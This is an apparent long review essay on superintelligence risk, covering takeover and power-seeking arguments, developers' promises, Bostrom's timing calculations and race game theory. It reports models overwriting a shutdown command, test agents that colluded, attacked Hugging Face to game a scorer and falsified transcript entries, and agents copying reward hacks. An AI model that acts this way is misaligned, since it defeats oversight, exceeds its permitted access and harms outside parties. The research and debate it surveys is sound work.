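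He concludes that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it, so the first to build it wouldn't possess it for long. Rendall and colleagues similarly suggest that a country might try to use superintelligence to put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but the superintelligence might take that position instead.

Aguirre distinguishes control from alignment. If the executive's staff really are loyal, she may like what they do in her absence, even though she isn't controlling them. Losing control of an AI system is worst when people can't tell whether it is loyal, and training doesn't give them a way to tell.

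### Why MIRI expects extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, goes much further. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI won't stop at human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. It adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

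MIRI supports the claim that nothing special happens at human level partly with the game of Go. In about a year, AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days, without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. The Go results are good evidence for the claim in a game with clear rules, but weaker evidence about running a country, where an AI can't play millions of practice games.

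Tarsney lists several ways in which a superhuman AI that valued power might be catastrophic. It might take power from people, which would be a catastrophe in itself. It might use its power for something fatal to us, such as turning the solar system into paperclips. Or it might wipe us out or enslave us so that we couldn't threaten it. Only some of these outcomes involve extinction, so someone could accept everything Aguirre says about control and still think MIRI's prediction of extinction is too specific.

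In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales questions an earlier step in the argument, the one from AI systems gaining power to people losing theirs. He counts as power anything, such as money, that helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. An AI that earned a fortune would gain power in this sense, but everyone else could still vote, own property and pass laws about AI. Bales thinks more work is needed to show that radical disempowerment is likely.

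### Whether AIs would seek power by default

Thorstad's main target is step 4, that nothing else the AI cares about outweighs the advantage of resisting. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- **Goal realization:** certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
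- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI could likewise see that power would be useful but have other reasons not to seize it. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh that harm. Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good argument that developers will build AIs like that.

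Thorstad discusses Russell's example of a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is reasonable evidence against the view that an AI must take its instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about what goals the model would pursue if it had real power, because a model could give the same moral reasons without being motivated by them.

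Thorstad's argument works better against MIRI's argument than against the one about shutdown. Few people would rob a bank, but many would quietly make themselves hard to sack. An AI that cared a good deal about people could similarly make itself hard to shut down, particularly if it thought they would be better off with it running.

Tarsney examines step 2, the claim about almost any goal, by asking what an agent would do if its goals were random, so that it was equally likely to want any outcome. He finds "an element of truth" in the idea that it would seek power. Suppose one choice leaves an AI able to bring about outcome A, B or C, and another leaves it only A. The first choice is at least as good whatever the AI wants. But if one choice leaves it able to bring about A or B, and another C or D, which choice gives it more power depends on its goal. Tarsney proves that such cases are unavoidable,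 so we often can't use instrumental convergence to predict what an agent will do unless we already know something about its goals. We can predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it achieve almost anything it might want. A superintelligence is the agent most likely to have that chance.

Shutdown also looks like one of the easier cases, because an AI that stays on can usually switch itself off later. But it can't go back and obey an order it has already disobeyed, so if it values obedience for its own sake, it loses something by staying on. Developers don't choose goals at random, and they train for obedience, so Tarsney's result is only a starting point for thinking about real systems. He takes no firm view on whether alignment will be hard enough to make power-seeking AI a catastrophic risk.

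Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, challenges step 1 by arguing that a system can push towards a goal without always doing whatever best advances it. An agent that always did so would have a reason to control everything that might affect the goal. Grace imagines an AI that makes the retailer Walmart more profitable. It plans and forecasts, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate customers' brains, because it behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. She calls such systems "pseudo-agents" and thinks customers may prefer them, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

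Grace's other objections concern whether an AI's goals would be bad enough to matter. She argues that an AI's values needn't match ours exactly, because people's values already differ and most of us could live in a world shaped by somebody else's. Writers on AI risk have argued that leaving one thing out of a list of human values, such as boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving the nose out of a face would ruin it too, yet AI systems that learn from pictures of faces don't forget the nose. She admits that this argument fails if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share our values, since its real ones could be almost anything.

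There is little evidence about how models respond to being shut down. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) mentions a report in which researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. They may have been trying to avoid being shut down, or just to finish the maths, and we can't tell which from their behaviour alone.

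### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In a much larger incident in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that started this usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

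The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They resemble the score-seeking clinic system because OpenAI wanted agents that solved the tasks but got agents that cared about appearing to have solved them. They also sought access and credentials, as instrumental convergence predicts. They attacked another company even though, like Grace's pseudo-agents, they probably weren't single-minded maximisers. Grace expected pseudo-agents to do little that was shocking.

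But some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, to get information for the others, which doesn't fit a simple drive for self-preservation. This might be because OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, but METR didn't investigate that. Many agents also wanted to tamper with the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, which all appeared to be small tests. The agents were targeting the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

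METR didn't examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident is therefore good evidence that capable agents can knowingly break rules on a large scale to pursue a goal nobody gave them, but weak evidence that a superintelligence would try to take over the world, because these agents' goal was much smaller.

The investigation itself supports Aguirre's argument about speed and scale. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the agents' analysis but couldn't rule them out. The investigators had a great advantage because the attackers wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, but a superintelligence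 might not do so.

### Cheating that spreads

OpenAI's agents influenced one another, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how strong such influence can be. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents were given programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. With one model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. The model and its instructions forbidding the cheat were the same in both cases, so testing a model alone may reveal little about how it will behave in a group.

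Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. A rejection signals that cheating isn't accepted, but the rejected work also shows other agents how to cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but one warning cut that number to 12 and two warnings cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat.

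One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This supports critics such as Thorstad, who doubt that capable AIs must pursue their goals no matter what. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

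The experiments tested cheating at programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they didn't directly test seeking power or resisting shutdown. They matter for superintelligence mainly if it consists of many agents working together, or if people rely on some AIs to supervise others. An AI supervisor that saw enough violations being accepted might begin to commit them itself. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests, which would reveal this kind of influence in any system that didn't realise it was being tested.

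## What developers expect to gain from building it

Many of the people trying to build superintelligence agree that nobody yet knows how to control it. In public, they mostly justify the work by what it could do for medicine, science and prosperity. Some also argue that if they stopped, less careful people would carry on without them.

### What the companies promise

Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, says the world wants "humanist superintelligence", which would stay controllable and, as he puts it elsewhere, "firmly in service to humanity". Briefly's *Microsoft creates a team to make 'humanist superintelligence'* lists the benefits he expects: a companion that helps people learn and work, expert medical diagnosis and treatment for far more of the world,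 and cheap clean energy. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, quotes him as saying that accelerating no matter what would be "a crazy suicide mission". Microsoft says it will put human control ahead of maximum capability, but that promise will be harder to keep if a rival pulls ahead.

OpenAI prefers to compare AI with electricity. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) describes power lines reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. The benefits came slowly and unevenly, but people no longer had to haul water or end their day at sunset. The comparison suits AI as a tool better than it suits a superintelligence, because an electric pump doesn't decide where the water goes. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) adds an argument about growth: more work becomes worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper.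 A shopkeeper who can't afford an accountant might have her books checked every night if it cost a few pence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more guarded. According to longform.social, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic describe three possible futures: AI's capabilities level off, AI keeps speeding up software development until something else holds it back, or AI systems build their own successors. They are least certain how the alignment problem would turn out in the third, and they want society to be ready to slow down.

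### Zuckerberg's superintelligence for everyone

In his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says he expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years and thinks it will matter more for invention than for automation. Everyone would have an agent working for them day and night, a tutor with "a PhD in every subject", and the means to start a business without investors or a large staff. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, once hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this to happen much sooner.

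Zuckerberg also predicts more jobs over time. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so it will make more sense to use it for valuable inventions than to replace people. Even if he is right, those jobs may not pay well. A clerk's wage can't rise far above the price of the computing power that could do her work, and OpenAI is trying to lower that price.

He rejects the idea of a single benevolent superintelligence because people want conflicting things, and it would have to favour some people's values over others'. His alternative is a balance of power in which everyone has a superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he thinks the courts would be fairer than they are now.

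Giving everyone an equally good AI lawyer might well make courts fairer, but Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so a rich litigant could still buy a better one. A balance of power also protects people only where defence can keep up with attack. Lawyers can answer each other in court, but someone who releases an engineered virus may kill many people before anybody's AI can respond. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, though he admits there are few precedents. He also wants the police and the army to have more AI than the people they guard against, which is hard to reconcile with a balance that "favors individuals".

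Zuckerberg's view of benevolent rulers is close to that of Sparrow, who thinks a friendly AI would still be our master. But giving everybody a superintelligence answers Sparrow's objection only if people can control the ones they are given, because superintelligences they couldn't control would still be their masters.

### Bostrom's case from lives saved

Bostrom has developed the medical promise into a full argument. In 2003, he predicted that superintelligence would bring explosive progress in every scientific field, and asked whether to hurry or delay it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he tries to answer that question for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies.

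Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live. A bypass operation might kill her, but if it succeeds, she gains years of better health. She would be foolish to consider only the risk of the operation.

Let *L*₀ be the years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, and *L*₁ the years she can expect if it arrives and all goes well. Suppose launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching then gives her (1 − *x*)*L*₁ expected years, which is more than *L*₀ if

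*x* < 1 − *L*₀/*L*₁

If people could expect to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 more with it, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,000, or 96%. Bostrom uses 40 and 1,400 years, which gives 97%. He gets 1,400 by assuming that medicine could keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and 1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400. He considers this conservative because a superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

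A year of life might also be better or worse than it is now. If a year after the launch is worth *q* times as much as a year today, the break-even risk becomes 1 − *L*₀/(*qL*₁):

| Expected years after success | Life half as good | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No risk worth taking | 33% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 1,400 | 94% | 97% | 99% |

Bostrom includes the 60-year case because ageing may prove untreatable. Even then, someone who wanted only to live as long as possible should accept a one in three chance of immediate death.

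### How long to wait

This sum compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay want something in between. Bostrom's further models include the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Someone with a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year should wait another year only if that raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about one-fortieth of its current value. Suppose the risk of failure is 20% today. Launching now gives 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years. If a year's research would cut the risk to 15%, waiting gives about 1,160, so she should wait. If it would cut the risk only to 19%, waiting gives about 1,110, so she should launch now.

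In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. When safety research is quick, people don't need to wait long, and when it is very slow, waiting gains them little. The best delay is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. If the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a working AGI, because they can then study the real system. He therefore often favours getting to AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before using it fully. The pause would have to come when a company had a finished product and strong commercial reasons to release it. He acknowledges that safety tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

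Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that medical progress would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, since most of them would still be alive then. So anyone who wants superintelligence in order to live longer has a reason to try narrower medical AI first.

### What the sum leaves out

The argument for accepting near-certain death depends heavily on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, Bostrom finds that discounting future years by 3% a year cuts the highest risk of death worth accepting from 97% to about 44%. He also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, so they don't value each extra year equally. Correcting for that alone,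 with a figure from health economics, lowers the 97% only to about 93%.

The sum also leaves out people who haven't been born yet. Suppose that, if humanity survives, 100 people will be born for every person now alive. If everyone alive today died of old age while researchers made AI safer, about 1% of all these lives would be lost. Waiting would be worth it if it removed a 2% risk of extinction. Bostrom mentions in a footnote his own earlier finding that, when future people count, even very long delays can be best if they reduce the risk. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect the best timing overall, and in the comments on the paper he adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct.

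That makes his conclusion narrower than it sounds, but the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for acceleration. He calls that position "abhorrent", even though at 58 he would be among those with most to gain from longer life.

The patient in the surgery example also chooses the operation for herself, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused. People would prefer different launch dates. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things being equal, want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and content. A 20-year-old could reasonably prefer to wait until a launch would be safer.

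People might also lose freedom or purpose even if the operation succeeds. The formula can include this loss by lowering *q*, but that barely changes the result when people could live 1,400 years. With no risk of death, launching would still score higher if each year were worth only a thirtieth of a year today. Many people would surely rather have 40 good years than 1,400 that were barely worth living. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might also deny that a long enough life can make up for lost freedom.

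### Warnings from Anthropic's staff

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. According to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that executives sound calmer in public than in private.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes posts by two of his former colleagues, both still at Anthropic, who backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said that more senior employees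 tended to be more worried. A few days later Joe Benton, a former manager of a safety team there, called for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian Express, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*, 2026).

These views are not unusual among people in the field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a letter from July in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development. It also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. The figure was 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

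Critics suspect that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations or to attract rules that would suit the biggest firms. That explanation doesn't fit Coxon very well. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He could be sincere and still be wrong, however. The posts don't explain where the 10% comes from, and VandeHei and Allen call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

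Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% estimate and still want to go ahead, because it is far below Bostrom's break-even risk, even with the 3% discount. But in the posts that Nolan quotes, Marks said the companies carry on because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors.

### Whether a careful developer should lead

Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If someone is going to build superintelligence whatever Anthropic does, it may seem better for the most careful company to build it first.

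Suppose a careful developer would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and its careless rival 20%. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15%. But a new competitor may also make both developers hurry. If that adds more than 5 percentage points to each developer's risk, the average rises above 20%, and the careful developer would do better to stay out. Joining could also reduce the risk in other ways, for instance if the careful developer publishes safety research that its rival uses.

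The argument also requires the developer to know that it is more careful than its rivals, and most developers seem to think they are. Suleyman wants Microsoft to build the safest systems. Zuckerberg says that if other companies lead, power will shift from individuals to institutions, so Meta should lead. They can't all be the most careful, but each can use the argument to justify going faster.

Anthropic's record gives it mixed support. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that Coxon thought the safety work at either company was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he didn't call it fake. According to Nolan, Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training after their models acted without permission during cybersecurity tests, which is what a careful developer should do. But she reports that both were working on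 more powerful models, and OpenAI had started training one on 28 August.

The same argument persuades individuals. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains his move from a charitable funder to a job helping to design Claude's character. Coxon left the industry and asked other researchers whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway". Each researcher may be right that the company would replace them. But if enough of them left together, the company might not be able to, so this is partly a prediction about what the researchers will do. Coxon thought agreements to slow down had become more realistic since the attack on Hugging Face.

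### Money, prestige and inevitability

The people who build superintelligence also expect to gain financially, long before it cures any disease. In September, Nolan reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Gioino (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped all mention of safety from its mission statement when it became a for-profit company, and that investors with a share of the profits now sit on its board. OpenAI says cheaper intelligence serves both its mission and the "economic engine that drives our business".

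The principles OpenAI published in April contrast somewhat with this. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", and it opposes letting AI concentrate power in a few hands. Meta says much the same about power, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that Zuckerberg's essay never mentions advertising. Meta's advertising brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, which helps pay for the computing power he describes. A personal agent that understands everything its owner cares about could be very valuable to an advertiser, although Zuckerberg promises strong privacy options.

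Profit doesn't fully explain why anyone would take a risk they think might kill them too. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, allows that OpenAI may have wanted impressive test results before selling shares, but his contacts have persuaded him that belief matters more than money. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on who wins a race to "the most powerful technology ever" care less about the damage they do on the way. Such people could also expect a place in history if they won.

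In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, suggests that the belief in superintelligence is itself a bid for power. He observes that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are often the ones building it. By presenting it as both inevitable and dangerous, he argues, they make themselves humanity's "reluctant guardians", who need huge investment, little regulation and the right to decide for everyone. Meanwhile, he says, governments set up task forces on hypothetical systems and neglect the warehouse workers whose movements software already controls.

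This explains much of why executives talk as they do. It is less convincing about regulation, because some of them ask for more of it. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he favoured binding rules to slow every company down. His position doesn't refute O'Sullivan, because large companies can benefit from rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow, but a rule that slowed OpenAI too would also do it some harm. A prediction may also be true even if it is useful to the person who makes it.

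### Whether anyone can build it, and what it would fix

Newport, a computer scientist, thinks this prediction is false. He says that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence, or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. He says that hoping models will design their own successors is a way to avoid the technical details. He thinks the real danger is closer to the Hugging Face attack, which he blames on reckless testing. He compares that testing to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the motorway in the hope that one will get far enough to win a prize.

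Nolan reports that two days before Newport wrote this, OpenAI told reporters about a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, so the companies' systems can clearly contribute to science. But success in mathematics is weak evidence of wisdom or social skill, which a superintelligence would also need, so Newport's claim that the companies can't build one is still unsettled. His point about recklessness doesn't depend on that claim, because the attack happened without superintelligence.

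*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) also doubts that a useful superintelligence is close, but some of its evidence consists of weaknesses that newer AI systems have since overcome. Its doubts about the benefits are less dated. Bats, chimpanzees and caterpillars are each clever in ways that suit their own lives, so intelligence isn't a single scale on which more is always more useful. A machine with the greatest possible intelligence might need so much time and computing power that its answer to climate change would come too late. A useful one would have to work on human problems at human speed, and enthusiasts rarely explain how being better than people at science or social skills would end poverty. The paper concludes that there is too little reason to take large risks now, such as burning more fuel to build an AI that is supposed to fix the climate.

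Rowson (2026) argues in *AGI* that the whole aim is wrong, because few of the world's major problems come from a shortage of intelligence and many come from greed, bad incentives and the pursuit of status. "The problem with Satan," he writes, "is not that he has a low IQ." He makes an exception for medicine, where more intelligence might help with incurable diseases. That exception is large, because Bostrom's argument is mostly about medicine. But Rowson's point partly applies to medicine too, since tuberculosis has been curable for decades and still kills more than a million people a year.

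Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a related conclusion in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. A superintelligence might design a drug in an afternoon, but patients would still have to wait for it to be tested, manufactured and paid for. Bostrom likewise doesn't expect medical discoveries by AI just short of AGI to reduce death rates quickly.

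His calculation can include these doubts. Let *s* be the probability that a superintelligence which harms nobody also gives people their 1,400 years, and suppose that otherwise they live another 40, as they would have without it. If *s* is 10%, a harmless superintelligence gives people 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 expected years, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 77%. If *s* is 1%, it falls to 25%. Doubt about the benefits must therefore be very strong to defeat the argument on its own. But if *s* is 10% and people also discount the future by 3% a year, the break-even risk is about 7%, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate of the danger.

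## Why competition pushes companies and states to build it

Fear of a rival can lead a government or a company to build a superintelligence that it would rather nobody built, even if it is neither reckless nor greedy. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain how sensible competitors reach an outcome they all wanted to avoid, and when they can escape it.

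### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams, which could be companies or countries. Each team has a random capability *c*, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster.

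A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much ability matters in the race compared with cutting corners. When μ is large, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is close to 0, the teams take almost no precautions.

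Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also runs an extra risk ε of disaster if it wins, which is an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and no team then has a reason to change.

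The safety level a team chooses depends on how much it knows. In this table, *k* is *en* − *e* + 1, *x* is the winner's capability, and Δ is the winner's lead over the runner-up. Any calculated safety level above 1 counts as 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Only its own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
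| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

The last row follows from what the runner-up can do. If the leader took more precautions than Δ/*e*, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
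|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility between teams racing to build superintelligence always makes disaster more likely, and adding more teams usually does too. Five moderately hostile teams are more dangerous than two bitter enemies. Competition among several companies could therefore matter as much as competition between two countries, even though a company that falls behind loses only business.

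Surprisingly, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many precautions without losing its lead. But teams that know only their own capability aren't always safer than teams that know everyone's. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

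More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the probability of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to come first out of five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research in which taking risks brings little advantage. Keeping capabilities secret might also help, but it makes trust harder to build. In 2013 they thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish their models' test scores, so rivals know more about each other, which moves them towards the more dangerous cases.

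The model stops at an enmity of 1, but real rivals' enmity might be higher. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials would tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

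### Two states and the chance to hold back

Every team in that model has already entered the race, but states might also decide not to build. Suppose two states each value winning at 10, a rival's win at −10, a catastrophe at −20 and mutual restraint at 0. If only one builds, the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If both build, they hurry, and the risk is 40%.

If one state builds alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4, and the other can expect 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−20) = −12. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so the 10 and the −10 cancel out and each can expect 0.4 × (−20) = −8. The table also gives the results for risks of 40% with a lone builder and 60% in a race.

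| Risk alone and in a race | Your choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | Hold back | 0 | −12 |
| 20% and 40% | Build | 4 | −8 |
| 40% and 60% | Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| 40% and 60% | Build | −2 | −12 |

At the lower risks, each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. So both build and each ends up with −8, although each would have had 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises not to build don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

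At the higher risks, a state that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, since mutual restraint is worth 0 and building alone is worth −2. It builds only if it expects its rival to build. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Only the risk of catastrophe has changed, and the prizes and penalties are the same as before. With these values, a state expects to do better by building alone than by mutual restraint only if it thinks its own risk of catastrophe is below one in three.

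If a race were more dangerous still, a state would do better to stay out, even if it were sure that its rival would build. Suppose the risk is 40% with a lone builder and 80% in a race. The state's payoff is then −16 if it joins and −14 if it stays out.

The two governments may believe different figures. If one believes 20% and 40%, it will build. The other may believe 40% and 60% and want mutual restraint, but once it knows what the first believes, it will build too, because by its own figures building then scores −12 and holding back scores −14. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race. If evidence of danger convinced both governments, it could change their choices more than any promise.

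Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states actually face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1, while a state that builds alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will. The confidence a state needs depends on how much it loses by building when its rival holds back, compared with how much it loses by holding back when its rival builds. Katzke and Futerman say instead that states need less confidence the more they prefer mutual restraint to a race. But in the 40% and 60% example, each state prefers restraint by 12 points and still needs to be more than 50% confident, because both losses are 2 points.

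Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the numbers. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that the first country to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each can develop it at a normal pace or speed up by neglecting safety. If only one speeds up, the slower country still has a probability *x* of finishing first. If either speeds up, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Speeding up alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*, so it is worth doing if

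(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.3, the left side is 16. If *c* is 10, both countries speed up, and if it is 25, they can both keep to a normal pace.

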